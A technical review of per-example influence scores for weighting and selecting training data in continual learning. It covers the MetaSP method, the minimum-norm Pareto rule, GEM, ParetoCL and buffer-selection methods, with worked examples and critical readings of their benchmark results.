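# Weighting and selecting training data by per-example influence in continual learning, and the risks of optimising on validation sets

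## Continual learning and the influence of a single training example

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks when most data from the earlier tasks is unavailable because of storage limits, privacy rules or cost. The tasks may be groups of image classes that arrive one after another, or successive rounds of fine-tuning for a language model. A model trained this way tends to lose earlier skills as it learns new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers use "stability" for keeping performance on old tasks and "plasticity" for learning the new one.

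Neural networks forget old tasks because of how they learn. At each step, the training algorithm takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's error on them as a number called the loss, and computes the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that would increase the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a short distance, scaled by the learning rate, in the opposite direction. If the batch contains only examples from the new task, the loss doesn't measure any damage to the old tasks.

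Replay is a common remedy. After each task the learner stores a small number of its examples in a replay buffer and mixes some of them into every later batch. This helps, but often not enough. In *Exploring Example Influence in Continual Learning*, Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran plain replay on Split CIFAR-10, a benchmark that divides 50,000 small photographs in ten classes into five tasks of two classes each. They measured accuracy on test sets, which are used only to report performance. With 300 images in the buffer, the model's accuracy on each task just after learning it averaged 96.73% over the five tasks. After the last task, its average accuracy on the same five test sets was 34.19%. The first four tasks had lost about 78 points each, on average. A buffer of 500 images raised the final average only to 40.45%.

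Those numbers come from the class-incremental setting, in which the model must choose among all the classes seen so far. In the task-incremental setting, the model is also told which task an input belongs to, so on this benchmark it chooses between only two classes. Plain replay with 300 images ended at 88.97% in that setting. Much of the class-incremental loss therefore comes from confusion between tasks, and the model can still largely tell a task's own two classes apart.

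Final accuracy is known only after training, so methods that weight or select examples during training use the losses on two validation sets instead. The loss on examples from the old tasks is a proxy for stability, and the loss on examples from the new task is a proxy for plasticity. A validation set is any set of examples whose loss guides choices about training. It is held out only if the model never trains on it, which is often not the case in continual learning. Sun and colleagues, for example, sample the old-task set from the replay buffer and the new-task set from the new task's own training data. The influence of a single training example can be described by how it affects each of the two losses.

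### From retraining to a formula

The most literal answer is an experiment. Train the model on all the data, remove one example, train again from the same starting point, and subtract: validation loss with the example minus validation loss without it. A positive result means the loss is higher when the example takes part, so the example harms. A negative result means it helps. (Papers differ on this. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use the opposite sign, under which a positive score marks a helpful example.)

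The experiment takes too much compute to be practical, because a single task of Split CIFAR-10 has 10,000 new images and each one needs its own extra training run. It is also noisy, because two runs on identical data produce different models if their random starting parameters or batch order differ, and that difference can hide the effect of one image.

The influence function replaces the experiment with a derivative. It comes from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel described it in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. Instead of deleting the example, give it slightly more weight. Write θ for the model's parameters, J(θ) for the average training loss, ℓ(θ) for the loss on the one example, and ε for the small extra weight. Training now looks for the parameters that minimise

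J(θ) + ε ℓ(θ).

Call the solution θ(ε), so that θ(0) is the ordinary trained model. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The first term becomes H · dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the square table of second derivatives of J, which records how the training loss curves in every direction. The second term leaves g, the gradient of the example's own loss. Solving gives

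dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g.

This is how far, and which way, the trained parameters shift for each unit of extra weight. One more application of the chain rule turns the shift into a change of validation loss. With v for the gradient of the validation loss,

influence = −vᵀ H⁻¹ g.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The vector g points in the direction that increases the example's loss, so giving the example more weight pushes the parameters along −g. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a displacement, which is long in directions where the training loss is flat and short where it rises steeply, because moving in those directions would raise the loss on the other training examples. The product with vᵀ (the sum of the products of matching entries) gives the effect on the validation loss. Deleting an example from a training set of N corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the influence divided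 by N approximates the result of the removal experiment.

### One gradient step in place of the Hessian

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. Sun and colleagues used ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, whose Hessian would have more than 100 trillion entries. The computation needed to invert a Hessian grows with the cube of the number of parameters. A method that reweights examples at every step would need a new Hessian each time.

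A second problem would remain even with more memory. The derivation assumes that the model is at a minimum of its training loss. A network halfway through training is far from one, and its loss may curve downwards in some directions, which makes the formula meaningless. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists this lack of convergence as one of two large sources of error in influence functions. The other is that the derivation in effect restarts training from the finished model, whereas the removal experiment trains from scratch.

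Online methods sidestep both problems by asking a smaller question: what would a little more weight on this example do to the validation loss after the very next step? They take a pseudo-update, a trial training step that the program measures and then discards. With learning rate α,

θ′(ε) = θ − α (batch gradient + ε g).

The derivative of θ′ with respect to ε is simply −α g. There is no minimum to solve for, so no Hessian appears, and the chain rule gives

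one-step influence = −α v · g,

where v · g is the dot product of the two gradients. If the example's gradient points roughly the same way as the validation gradient, a step that reduces the example's loss reduces the validation loss too, and the influence is negative. If they point in opposing directions, learning the example pushes the validation loss up. Set beside the full formula, the one-step version has put the constant α where H⁻¹ stood, and so treats the loss as equally curved in all directions.

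### Three examples, six scores

Suppose a model has two parameters and a learning rate of 0.1. The old-task validation gradient is (1, −0.5) and the new-task validation gradient is (−0.5, 1). Their dot product is −1, so a gradient descent step on one loss raises the other. The batch contains three examples with gradients a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, −1). The dot product of c with the old-task gradient is 1 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1.5, and multiplying by −0.1 gives a score of −0.15. The other five scores are calculated in the same way.

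| Example | Gradient | Old-task influence | New-task influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | −0.1 | +0.05 |
| b | (0, 1) | +0.05 | −0.1 |
| c | (1, −1) | −0.15 | +0.15 |

Each unit of extra weight on a lowers the old-task loss by about 0.1 and raises the new-task loss by half as much. So a protects stability but reduces plasticity, and b does the reverse. Of the three examples, c lowers the old-task loss the most and raises the new-task loss the most. An example can still help both old and new tasks when the two validation gradients conflict. For instance, one with a gradient of (1, 1) would score −0.05 in each column.

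The influence calculation is the same whichever task an example came from. Sun and colleagues computed scores from pseudo-updates on Split CIFAR-10 with a 500-image buffer, and counted their signs. As one would expect, most buffer images lowered the old-task loss and raised the new-task loss, and most new images did the opposite. But some images in each group did not follow their group's pattern, and a rule that weighted whole tasks would miss them. Very large positive or negative scores were rare. Their method, MetaSP, combines each example's old-task and new-task scores into one.

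The small example also shows that dropping the Hessian can change whether b appears to help or harm the old tasks. Suppose the Hessian had rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Its inverse has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the full formula gives b an old-task influence of −0.5. With this curvature, b helps the old tasks, although it was mildly harmful according to the one-step score.

Some methods approximate the Hessian instead of using it in full or leaving it out. K-FAC, one of the best-known approximations, handles each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of the Hessian with a product of two much smaller matrices. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied an approximation from this family to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and retrained them thousands of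 times on random halves of those images. Influence scores predicted the retrained models' losses better when the approximation was closer to the true Hessian, though this advantage shrank late in training.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the no-Hessian option on GPT-2-style language models. They trained models with and without the sentences that carry a given grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence scores identified those sentences. Scores based on gradient similarity alone were consistently the weakest of the three kinds they compared. Even the better kinds gave uneven results. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences, the share with the right property reached 86% for one grammatical pattern but only 30% for another.

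### Online reweighting in 2018

The one-step score was first used in deep learning to handle bad training data, not to prevent forgetting. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) began with a conflict between two rules for weighting examples. If some labels are wrong, it makes sense to favour examples with a low loss, since those are probably labelled correctly. If some classes are rare, it makes sense to favour examples with a high loss, since those probably belong to the rare classes. Neither rule works on a training set with both faults. They argued that the training data alone cannot determine which examples to favour, and that this requires a small validation set with clean labels and balanced classes.

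Ideally, their proposal is a bilevel optimisation that chooses the example weights so that the model trained with them does best on the validation set. Solving this exactly would require a full training run for every trial set of weights, so Ren and colleagues took one optimisation step per batch instead. All weights in the batch start at zero, and the program computes each example's one-step influence on the clean validation loss. Examples with a positive influence, which raise the loss, get weight zero. The rest get weights in proportion to how much they lower it, scaled to sum to one. Applied to the old-task column above, the rule gives a, b and c the weights 0.4, 0 and 0.6. It discards b, the only example that helps the new task, so a continual learner also needs the second column.

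The experiments used very little clean data. In telling handwritten 4s from 9s, with one class up to 200 times as common as the other, ten balanced validation images kept the rise in error to around two points, while the standard remedies for imbalance did far worse. The noisy-label results were more mixed. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random and 1,000 clean images, the method reached 86.92% accuracy, against 78.66% for ordinary training followed by fine-tuning on the clean images. But random example weights with the same fine-tuning reached 86.55%, so on this test most of the gain came from the disturbance that uneven weights bring to training, and almost none from the influence scores.

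The gap between random weights and the method was larger under a harder kind of noise, in which all the wrong labels were the same class. With ten clean images per class, random weights reached 69.51% accuracy and the method reached 86.73%. The strongest competing method, which was given the true share of clean labels in each class and fine-tuned on the same clean images, reached 85.98%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the method's lead over the best competitor was wider, at 59.30% against 55.75%.

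Ren and colleagues also varied the size of the validation set. Cutting it to 15 images lowered accuracy by about two points, and accuracy stopped improving beyond 100 images. With no label noise, the method was slightly less accurate than ordinary training, which they attributed to sampling bias in the validation set. Training took about three times as long. They also proved that, for a small enough learning rate and under smoothness conditions, the validation loss never rises from one step to the next. This guarantee covers only the loss on the validation images used in training.

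*DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds per-example selection and weighting to a widely used framework for fine-tuning language models, and users can turn them on with a few lines in a configuration file. The selection methods still include gradient-based scores, but the only weighting method uses training loss, a signal that Ren and colleagues had found self-contradictory.

### How accurate influence estimates are

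The usual test of influence estimates is to remove random subsets of the training data, retrain, and correlate the predicted losses with the real ones. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, showed that near-perfect prediction is possible by differentiating the validation loss through every step of the training run, with the run's random choices held fixed. When they removed random 1% subsets from the training set of a CIFAR-10 classifier, they got a correlation of 0.96, while the best earlier methods got 0.25. On the language model Gemma-2B, they got 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. So influence can be predicted accurately even in deep networks, and the weakness is in the estimates that use less compute. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, point out that the method needs a separate backward pass through the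 whole run for each quantity it attributes to the training data, and that each pass takes roughly as much compute as training. The average loss on a validation set counts as one quantity, so two passes would cover the old tasks and the new one. But the passes could begin only after the run had finished, too late to steer it.

Practitioners care less about this kind of accuracy than about whether the scores pick better data, and there is little evidence that scores that are quick to compute do so. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for such methods on language models, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used gradient similarity to choose fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter model. The model scored 58.4% on a test of general knowledge and 57.8% on school mathematics, against 60.2% and 59.6% with randomly chosen data, and gradient similarity took eleven times the computation. Comparing the model's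 internal representations of the examples, which needs no gradients, did a little better than random on the first test. No method won across all the benchmark's tasks. In the tests on finding toxic examples and tracing facts, raw dot products also did worse than cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the gradients. The one-step influence is a raw dot product, so one example with an unusually large gradient can dominate a batch.

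*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested most directly whether influence scores predict the effect of changing an example's weight. It used influence with an approximate Hessian to find the fine-tuning examples that should most strengthen or weaken four language models' tendency to decline unanswerable questions, then doubled the weight of those examples or deleted them. The effects were unstable and sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples changed the behaviour strongly, so the scores had found examples that matter but did not reliably predict the effect of changing their weight. One possible reason, given in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), is that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. Online reweighting is less exposed to this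 problem than a forecast of a whole training run, because the dot product is a good first-order guide to how a single small step changes the validation loss. Only a full training run can show whether thousands of such steps produce a model that remembers its old tasks.

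## MetaSP: weighting each example by its effect on old and new tasks

Each training example now has two scores, one for the old tasks and one for the new task, but a training step needs a single weight per example. MetaSP, Sun and colleagues' method, converts the two scores into one weight again for each batch.

The first task has no predecessors to protect, so the model learns it in the ordinary way. From the second task on, each step starts with four random draws. The program takes 32 images from the new task and 32 from the replay buffer, and these 64 images form the training batch. It also draws the two validation sets. It then does the following:

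1. It attaches a perturbation εᵢ, a small extra weight that starts at zero, to each example i. It takes a pseudo-update on the batch loss plus the sum of the terms εᵢ ℓᵢ(θ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The trial parameters θ′ are therefore a function of all 64 perturbations.
2. It computes the trial model's loss on the old-task validation set and differentiates that loss with respect to the perturbations. This gives a vector s, which holds one old-task influence per example. The same computation on the new-task validation set gives a vector p.
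3. It discards the trial model and fuses the two vectors into one, I* = γ s + (1 − γ) p, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.
4. It goes back to the parameters it had before the pseudo-update and takes the real step, in which example i has the weight 1 − I*ᵢ.

Each entry of s and p is the one-step influence −α v · g, where v is the validation gradient just after the trial step. Differentiating back through the trial step gives the scores of all 64 examples at once, so the program doesn't have to store 64 separate gradients with 11 million entries each.

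An example with a positive fused score is harmful and gets a weight below 1, while a helpful example gets a weight above 1. The weight has exactly this form if the batch loss is a sum over the examples. Sun and colleagues define the loss as an average, so each example's ordinary share is 1/64, and the same fused score changes that share 64 times as much in relative terms.

### The minimum-norm rule

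The remaining choice is γ. MetaSP sets it to the value that makes the fused vector as short as possible. Geometrically, s and p are two points, the possible fused vectors lie on the straight line segment between them, and the rule picks the point of the segment nearest the origin. The squared length of the fused vector is

‖γ s + (1 − γ) p‖² = ‖p − γ (p − s)‖².

This is a quadratic function of γ. Setting its derivative to zero, and clipping the result so that it stays between 0 and 1, gives

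γ = min( max( (p − s) · p / ‖p − s‖², 0 ), 1 ).

Sun and colleagues took this closed form from Sener and Koltun's *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018), which used it to train one network on several tasks at once. The closed form is part of the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012.

In the earlier calculation, examples a, b and c had old-task scores s = (−0.1, 0.05, −0.15) and new-task scores p = (0.05, −0.1, 0.15). The difference p − s is (0.15, −0.15, 0.3). Its dot product with p is 0.0675 and its squared length is 0.135, so γ = 0.5. The fused scores are −0.025 for a, −0.025 for b and 0 for c, so the weights are 1.025, 1.025 and 1.

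Example c has the largest score in each column, but its weight does not change because its help to the old tasks cancels its harm to the new one.

Substituting the one-step formula into the weight shows what MetaSP rewards. The weight of example i is

1 + α gᵢ · (γ v_old + (1 − γ) v_new),

so an example gains weight when its gradient agrees with a blend of the two validation gradients. In the calculation above the blend is (0.25, 0.25). The gradients of a and b both point partly along it, and the gradient of c is perpendicular to it. The formula also shows that the adjustment is proportional to the learning rate. MetaSP tilts the batch slightly towards some examples, and it would discard one only if the fused score reached 1.

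The rule gives more weight to whichever objective has the smaller scores. If all the new-task scores in the example were four times as large, γ would rise from 0.5 to about 0.81, and the old-task scores would get most of the weight. This keeps the new task, which often has larger gradients, from outweighing the old ones. However, the balance between stability and plasticity then depends on the size of the gradients in that batch, and the user never specifies how much an old task matters relative to a new one.

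### What Pareto optimality promises here

Sun and colleagues justify the rule using Pareto optimality. One choice of perturbations dominates another if its loss is no higher on either validation set and lower on at least one. A choice is Pareto optimal if no other choice dominates it.

The mathematics supports a weaker statement. Sener and Koltun, citing Désidéri, explain that if the minimum-norm vector is zero, the current point is "Pareto stationary"; otherwise, the vector gives a direction that improves every objective. A Pareto stationary point need not be Pareto optimal, just as a point with zero slope need not be a minimum. In MetaSP the fused vector is usually not zero, so moving the weights a little against the fused scores lowers both validation losses, compared with leaving all the weights at 1.

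To first order, the change in a validation loss is the sum of each example's weight times its score. In the example above, setting all weights to 1 lowers the old-task loss by 0.2 and raises the new-task loss by 0.1. MetaSP's weights lower the old-task loss by 0.20125 and raise the new-task loss by 0.09875, so both losses end up 0.00125 lower than with all weights at 1. The rule guarantees this improvement from adjusting the weights, but it doesn't guarantee that the whole step lowers both losses, and here the new-task loss still rises.

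The resulting weights are also not Pareto optimal. Weights of 1.05, 1.05 and 1, which double the adjustment, would improve both losses by 0.0025 and so dominate MetaSP's weights. The method takes only one step in a direction that helps both objectives, although Sun and colleagues state that the algorithm guarantees a Pareto optimum.

Even a true Pareto optimum would guarantee little about the finished model. It only means that neither old nor new tasks can be improved without making the other worse, so a model that remembers every old task and learns nothing new can qualify, as can one that does the reverse. MetaSP also applies the criterion to a single batch, with losses measured on two small samples. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023) points out that when the gradients come from samples, the plain minimum-norm rule gives a biased estimate of the combining weight γ,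 and therefore of the direction. Because γ is a ratio of noisy quantities, its average over many samples differs from its value on the full data. MetaSP computes γ from fresh samples at every step.

### Combining objectives on the model's gradient

Most methods that balance old and new tasks adjust the direction of the parameter update rather than the weight of individual examples. An influential one is GEM, introduced in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017). Lopez-Paz and Ranzato argued that minimising the loss on stored examples together with the loss on new data would make the model overfit the few stored examples. GEM therefore minimises the new-task loss under the constraint that the loss on each earlier task's stored examples does not rise. Those losses may still fall, so learning a new task can improve performance on an old one.

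Checking the condition directly would require a saved copy of the old model, so Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the gradients instead. If the proposed gradient has a non-negative dot product with the gradient of the loss on each old task's stored examples, a small step is unlikely to raise any of those losses, and the program uses the proposed gradient. Otherwise, it uses the nearest gradient that passes the test, which it finds by solving a small optimisation problem with one variable per old task. Both this test and MetaSP assume that the loss is nearly linear over one step and that the stored examples are representative of the old tasks.

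In the worked example, the new task's gradient is (−0.5, 1), the old task's is (1, −0.5), and the learning rate is 0.1. An ordinary step on the new task lowers its loss by 0.125 and raises the old-task loss by 0.1. Because the two gradients conflict, GEM replaces the new task's gradient with (0.3, 0.6), which leaves the old-task loss unchanged and lowers the new-task loss by 0.045. The minimum-norm rule gives the gradient (0.25, 0.25), which lowers both losses by 0.0125. MetaSP uses the minimum-norm rule only to adjust the weights around an ordinary replay step, so its step can lower one loss substantially while raising the other.

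GEM uses one gradient for the new data and one for each old task, so it cannot favour one image over another within a group. MetaSP can weight images individually because it runs the minimum-norm calculation on vectors with one entry per example. But MetaSP's actual update is always a weighted mixture of the batch's gradients, while GEM can produce a direction that no positive weighting of the new examples would give.

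GEM did well in the task-incremental setting it was designed for. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes and showed the model each image once. GEM's final average accuracy was 48.7% with 200 stored images and 65.4% with 5,120. An earlier replay method, iCaRL, went from 43.6% to 50.8% over the same range. In the harder class-incremental setting, Sun and colleagues measured 37.51% for GEM on Split CIFAR-10 with 300 stored images and 36.95% with 500, so the extra images did not help. GEM is also slow because it needs a gradient for every earlier task at every step.

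*Pareto Continual Learning* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer approach that avoids settling on one trade-off during training. The paper begins with an experiment on Split CIFAR-10 that trained several models at each stage, each with a different balance between the replay loss and the new-task loss, and kept the one with the best average test accuracy. The best balance changed from stage to stage. Because this procedure uses test sets to choose the model, it gives an upper bound and cannot be used as a method.

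ParetoCL trains a single "preference-conditioned" model, which takes as input an image and two numbers that set the relative importance of stability and plasticity. A small auxiliary network turns these numbers into the parameters of the classifier's last layer, and the rest of the network is the same for all preferences. Training samples five preferences per batch and minimises the correspondingly weighted losses. At test time, the model tries 20 preferences on each image and keeps the most confident prediction, meaning the one with the lowest entropy. MetaSP instead sets the balance during training, based on the geometry of each batch.

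Lai and colleagues compared ParetoCL with replay and with the minimum-norm rule applied directly to the model's two task gradients. When each model saw the data once, final accuracy on the class-incremental version of Split CIFAR-10 was 33.14% for plain replay, 52.27% for the minimum-norm rule and 59.95% for ParetoCL. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, the accuracies were 15.12%, 16.54% and 24.45%, in the same order. The minimum-norm rule gained 19 points over replay on Split CIFAR-10 but less than two on CIFAR-100.

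ParetoCL took almost three times as long to train as one pass of replay. Replay with three passes took longer than ParetoCL and reached 46.30% on Split CIFAR-10, so the extra computation does not explain the whole gain. ParetoCL's advantage is less consistent when training runs for several epochs (passes through the data). Two competing methods reached just over 30% on CIFAR-100 with five epochs per task, against 28.79% for ParetoCL.

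These scores cannot be compared directly with MetaSP's. Lai and colleagues leave MetaSP out of their main comparison, and their plain replay reaches 64.13% on Split CIFAR-10 with five epochs per task, far above any replay score Sun and colleagues report for that benchmark. The differences in training set-up between the two papers change scores by more than the gains either paper attributes to its method.

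### Results on three image benchmarks

Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on Split CIFAR-10, Split CIFAR-100 (ten tasks of ten classes) and Split Mini-ImageNet. Split Mini-ImageNet has 100 classes of photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and divided into five tasks. Each task ran for 50 epochs, and all results are averages over five fixed random seeds. The comparisons included eight other methods that store old examples. Joint training, in which the model has the data from all tasks at once, served as the upper bound.

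The table gives final average accuracy (%) in the class-incremental setting. "Influence-based storage" means that MetaSP also uses its scores to choose which images stay in the buffer.

| Benchmark | Stored images | Plain replay | Best other method | MetaSP | MetaSP with influence-based storage | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 300 | 34.19 | 38.53 | 42.42 | 43.76 | 91.79 |
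| Split CIFAR-10 | 500 | 40.45 | 44.27 | 49.16 | 50.10 | 91.79 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 500 | 13.75 | 15.91 | 18.96 | 19.28 | 71.25 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 17.56 | 22.79 | 24.78 | 25.72 | 71.25 |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 500 | 11.00 | 11.09 | 12.48 | 12.74 | 44.39 |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 1,000 | 11.35 | 11.73 | 14.43 | 14.54 | 44.39 |

MetaSP had the highest accuracy in every row. On Split CIFAR-10 with 300 stored images, it beat plain replay by about eight points, and the standard deviation across seeds was below two points for both methods. With 300 images it also beat plain replay with 500. Almost all of the gain came from forgetting less. Both methods had practically the same accuracy on a task just after learning it, but accuracy on earlier tasks later dropped by an average of 68 points with MetaSP, about ten points less than with plain replay.

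On the same benchmark, MetaSP still ended far below joint training, by 49 points, or 48 with influence-based storage. Plain replay ended 58 points below, so weighting and storage together closed about a sixth of the gap between plain replay and joint training.

On Split CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images, the best method after MetaSP was GDumb, which trains a new model on only the stored images. It reached 44.27%, more than plain replay, which trains on the stored images and all the new data. This suggests that the class-incremental baselines are weak, and MetaSP's 49.16% is less than five points above GDumb's result.

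In the task-incremental setting, MetaSP's gains over replay depended on the benchmark. On Split CIFAR-10 with 300 images, MetaSP reached 89.40% against 88.97% for replay, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. GEM did about as well, at 89.34%. The gains were larger on Split CIFAR-100 with 500 images (70.03% against 66.82%) and on Mini-ImageNet (32.59% against 28.97%), so on these two benchmarks weighting also helped the model tell apart the classes within a task.

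### Storing by influence

MetaSP updates its buffer once, at the end of each task. It first averages the fused scores that each training image received across many batches. It then groups the new task's images into clusters of similar images, one for each place the buffer has for the new task, and stores the most helpful image from each cluster. To make room, it removes the same number of images from the buffer, those with the most harmful averages.

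Clustering mattered more than influence scores in choosing which images to store. On class-incremental Split CIFAR-10 with a memory of 500 images, MetaSP reached 49.16% accuracy with randomly stored images, 47.55% with clustering alone, and 50.10% with clustering and influence scores together. Storing the images with the best scores, without clustering, reduced accuracy to 38.50%, lower than plain replay, because the top-ranked images were too alike to represent a whole task. Combining clustering with scores gains about one point over random storage, and the standard deviations are about 1.3 to 1.5 points, so this experiment is weak evidence that influence scores improve storage. Storage choices also affect later rounds of selection, and *Regularizing Second-Order Influences for Continual Learning* (Sun, Mu and Hua, 2023) analyses this interference.

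### Where the gain may come from

Sun and colleagues recorded which examples had helpful fused scores on Split CIFAR-10, in runs that did not use the scores for weighting or storage. Of the 500 stored images, 373 had a helpful score during the second task, and at least 496 did during each later task. Of the 10,000 new images per task, 6,265 had a helpful score during the second task, and between 4,436 and 4,485 did during each later task.

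So from the third task on, nearly every stored image would get a weight above 1, and slightly more than half of the new images would get a weight below 1. The fused scores therefore work partly by increasing the overall share of replay, which a constant multiplier on the replay loss could do without any influence calculation. Sun and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a multiplier. They also don't report a test with random weights, which nearly matched influence-based weights in one of Ren and colleagues' noisy-label experiments.

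Two versions of MetaSP, one using only the old-task influence scores and the other only the new-task scores, achieved a better combination of initial and final accuracy than the competing methods. Using both sets of scores gave a more even balance. It is a little surprising that either set is enough to beat the other methods, since most stored images help the old tasks and harm the new one. If the new-task scores alone set the weights, most stored images would lose weight, and one would expect more forgetting. One explanation is that part of the gain comes from something else that all the versions share.

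A MetaSP step is slow. On Split CIFAR-10 it took 0.250 seconds, against 0.013 for plain replay and 0.290 for GEM. Sun and colleagues therefore use the method only in the last 5 of each task's 50 epochs. In the first 45, which they call naive fine-tuning, the model learns the new task "without interference" from the buffer. With this schedule, total training time was 5,898 seconds, about 2.2 times that of plain replay and less than a quarter of GEM's 24,768. They tried using MetaSP for one to eight epochs and chose five because accuracy on new tasks had almost stopped improving by then.

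MetaSP therefore appears to differ from plain replay in its schedule as well as its weights, since replay ordinarily uses the buffer throughout training. With batches of 32 new and 32 stored images and a buffer of 300, a model that replays for all 50 epochs sees each stored image more than 1,600 times per task. A model that replays only in the last five epochs sees each one about 170 times and has much less opportunity to memorise it. Sun and colleagues do not report unweighted replay on the same 45-plus-5 schedule, which would show how much of the eight-point gain comes from the influence scores.

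There is some evidence that MetaSP's scores are reasonable. In a test on 1,000 training images of clothing, using a small network with one hidden layer, the scores had the same sign as the full influence function for 965 images. Three methods that approximate the inverse Hessian matched the sign for between 846 and 924. This is encouraging, but the network was far smaller than ResNet-18, and MetaSP's weights depend on the size of the scores as well as their sign. Using up to five trial steps instead of one raised accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 slightly and increased training time in proportion.

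### Validation sets that overlap with training data

MetaSP has no held-out data. At every step the program draws two new validation sets, one for the old tasks from 10% of the buffer and one for the new task from 10% of the new data seen so far. The model also trains on the buffer and the new data. With 300 stored images, the old-task set contains 30. By the fifth task of Split CIFAR-10, those 30 images represent eight old classes, an average of fewer than four per class. The replay batch comes from the same 300 images, so on average about three of the 30 are also in the batch whose weights they help to set. Such an image tends to look helpful because extra weight on it lowers its own loss, and the score does not separate this effect from real help to the old task.

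Over the course of training, resampling draws from the whole buffer, so the result depends less on any one draw. It cannot add information about old images that the buffer does not contain. In Sun and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose as the validation sets grew. They report that MetaSP performs poorly with very small buffers, which give the model less to rehearse and make the old-task validation set less accurate. They also consider MetaSP too slow for online learning, in which the model sees each example only once.

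## Choosing replay examples over many rounds

MetaSP chooses which images to store once per task, using clusters and averaged scores. Other work treats this choice as a bilevel optimisation. Of all the subsets small enough to fit in the buffer, the program looks for the one on which a model could train alone and end with the lowest loss on everything seen so far. In symbols, it chooses a set C of at most m examples to minimise

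Σ ℓ_z(θ*(C)), summed over all examples z seen so far,

where θ*(C) stands for the parameters that minimise the summed loss on C. The set is the outer variable and the model is the inner one.

Nobody can solve this exactly, because there are more than 10^580 ways to pick 300 images out of 10,000, and the old examples in the outer sum are no longer available. The objective is also a simplification, since the model will train on the buffer together with the next task, never on the buffer alone. *CARES* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2026) defines the more realistic goal as finding the buffer whose replay during the next task leaves the lowest loss on the tasks so far. But the program has to choose the buffer before the next task arrives, so every practical method optimises a substitute.

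### Reservoir sampling

The simplest approach is to sample at random, without using the objective. Reservoir sampling fills the buffer with the first m examples. When example t arrives, the program stores it with probability m/t, in place of a stored example picked at random. An example already in the buffer stays there with probability 1 − (m/t)(1/m) = (t − 1)/t. If its chance of being in the buffer was m/(t − 1) before this step, it is m/t afterwards, the same as the new example's.

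At every moment, each example seen so far is equally likely to be in the buffer. The method needs no gradients or task boundaries, and *SLE-FNO* (2026) notes that its low overhead has made it a common baseline. But equal probability also means that small tasks get few places in the buffer. If one task supplies 2,000 examples and four others supply 200 each, a buffer of 300 will hold only about 21 examples from each of the small tasks.

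### Gradient diversity and greedy coresets

Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*, applied GEM's gradient test to single examples, so that a proposed gradient must not conflict with the gradient of any past example. A buffer holds only some of those examples, and the learner no longer checks the rest, so the set of permitted updates grows. Aljundi and colleagues looked for the subset of examples that lets it grow least. Because the size of this set is hard to compute in many dimensions, they instead minimised the sum of the cosine similarities between all pairs of stored gradients, which makes their directions as varied as possible.

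If the buffer has room for two of the three gradients used earlier, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, −1), the rule picks b and c, whose cosine similarity is −0.71, compared with 0 for a and b and 0.71 for a and c. In this case dropping a does no harm, because a is the sum of b and c, so any update that satisfies the conditions for b and c also satisfies the condition for a. A buffer with a and c would allow many updates that harm b.

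Aljundi and colleagues also built a faster greedy version. On an online version of Split CIFAR-10 with 1,000 stored images, it reached 33.56% accuracy, against 28.6% for random selection. This random baseline pooled each new batch with the buffer and kept a random 1,000 images, which favours recent ones, unlike reservoir sampling. By the end, 849 of its stored images came from the last task and 24 from the first three tasks combined. The comparison with reservoir sampling used streams of handwritten digits with the imbalance described above, 2,000 images from one task and 200 from each of the others. With 300 stored images, reservoir sampling averaged 69.12% accuracy and the greedy rule 77.96%.

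A rule that selects examples with unusual gradients may favour mislabelled ones. Once the buffer is full, the greedy version considers a new example only if its gradient conflicts with those of ten randomly chosen stored examples, and a mislabelled image is likely to pass that test. Aljundi and colleagues did not include outliers in their analysis.

Borsos, Mutný and Krause (2020) worked directly on the bilevel problem in *Coresets via Bilevel Optimization for Continual Learning and Streaming*. A coreset is a small weighted subset of a dataset on which a model can train almost as well as on the whole. Their algorithm starts with one random example. In each round, it tunes the weights of the examples chosen so far, then computes every example's influence, which is how a little more weight on that example would change the loss on the full dataset. It adds the example with the most negative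 influence, meaning the one that would reduce the loss most.

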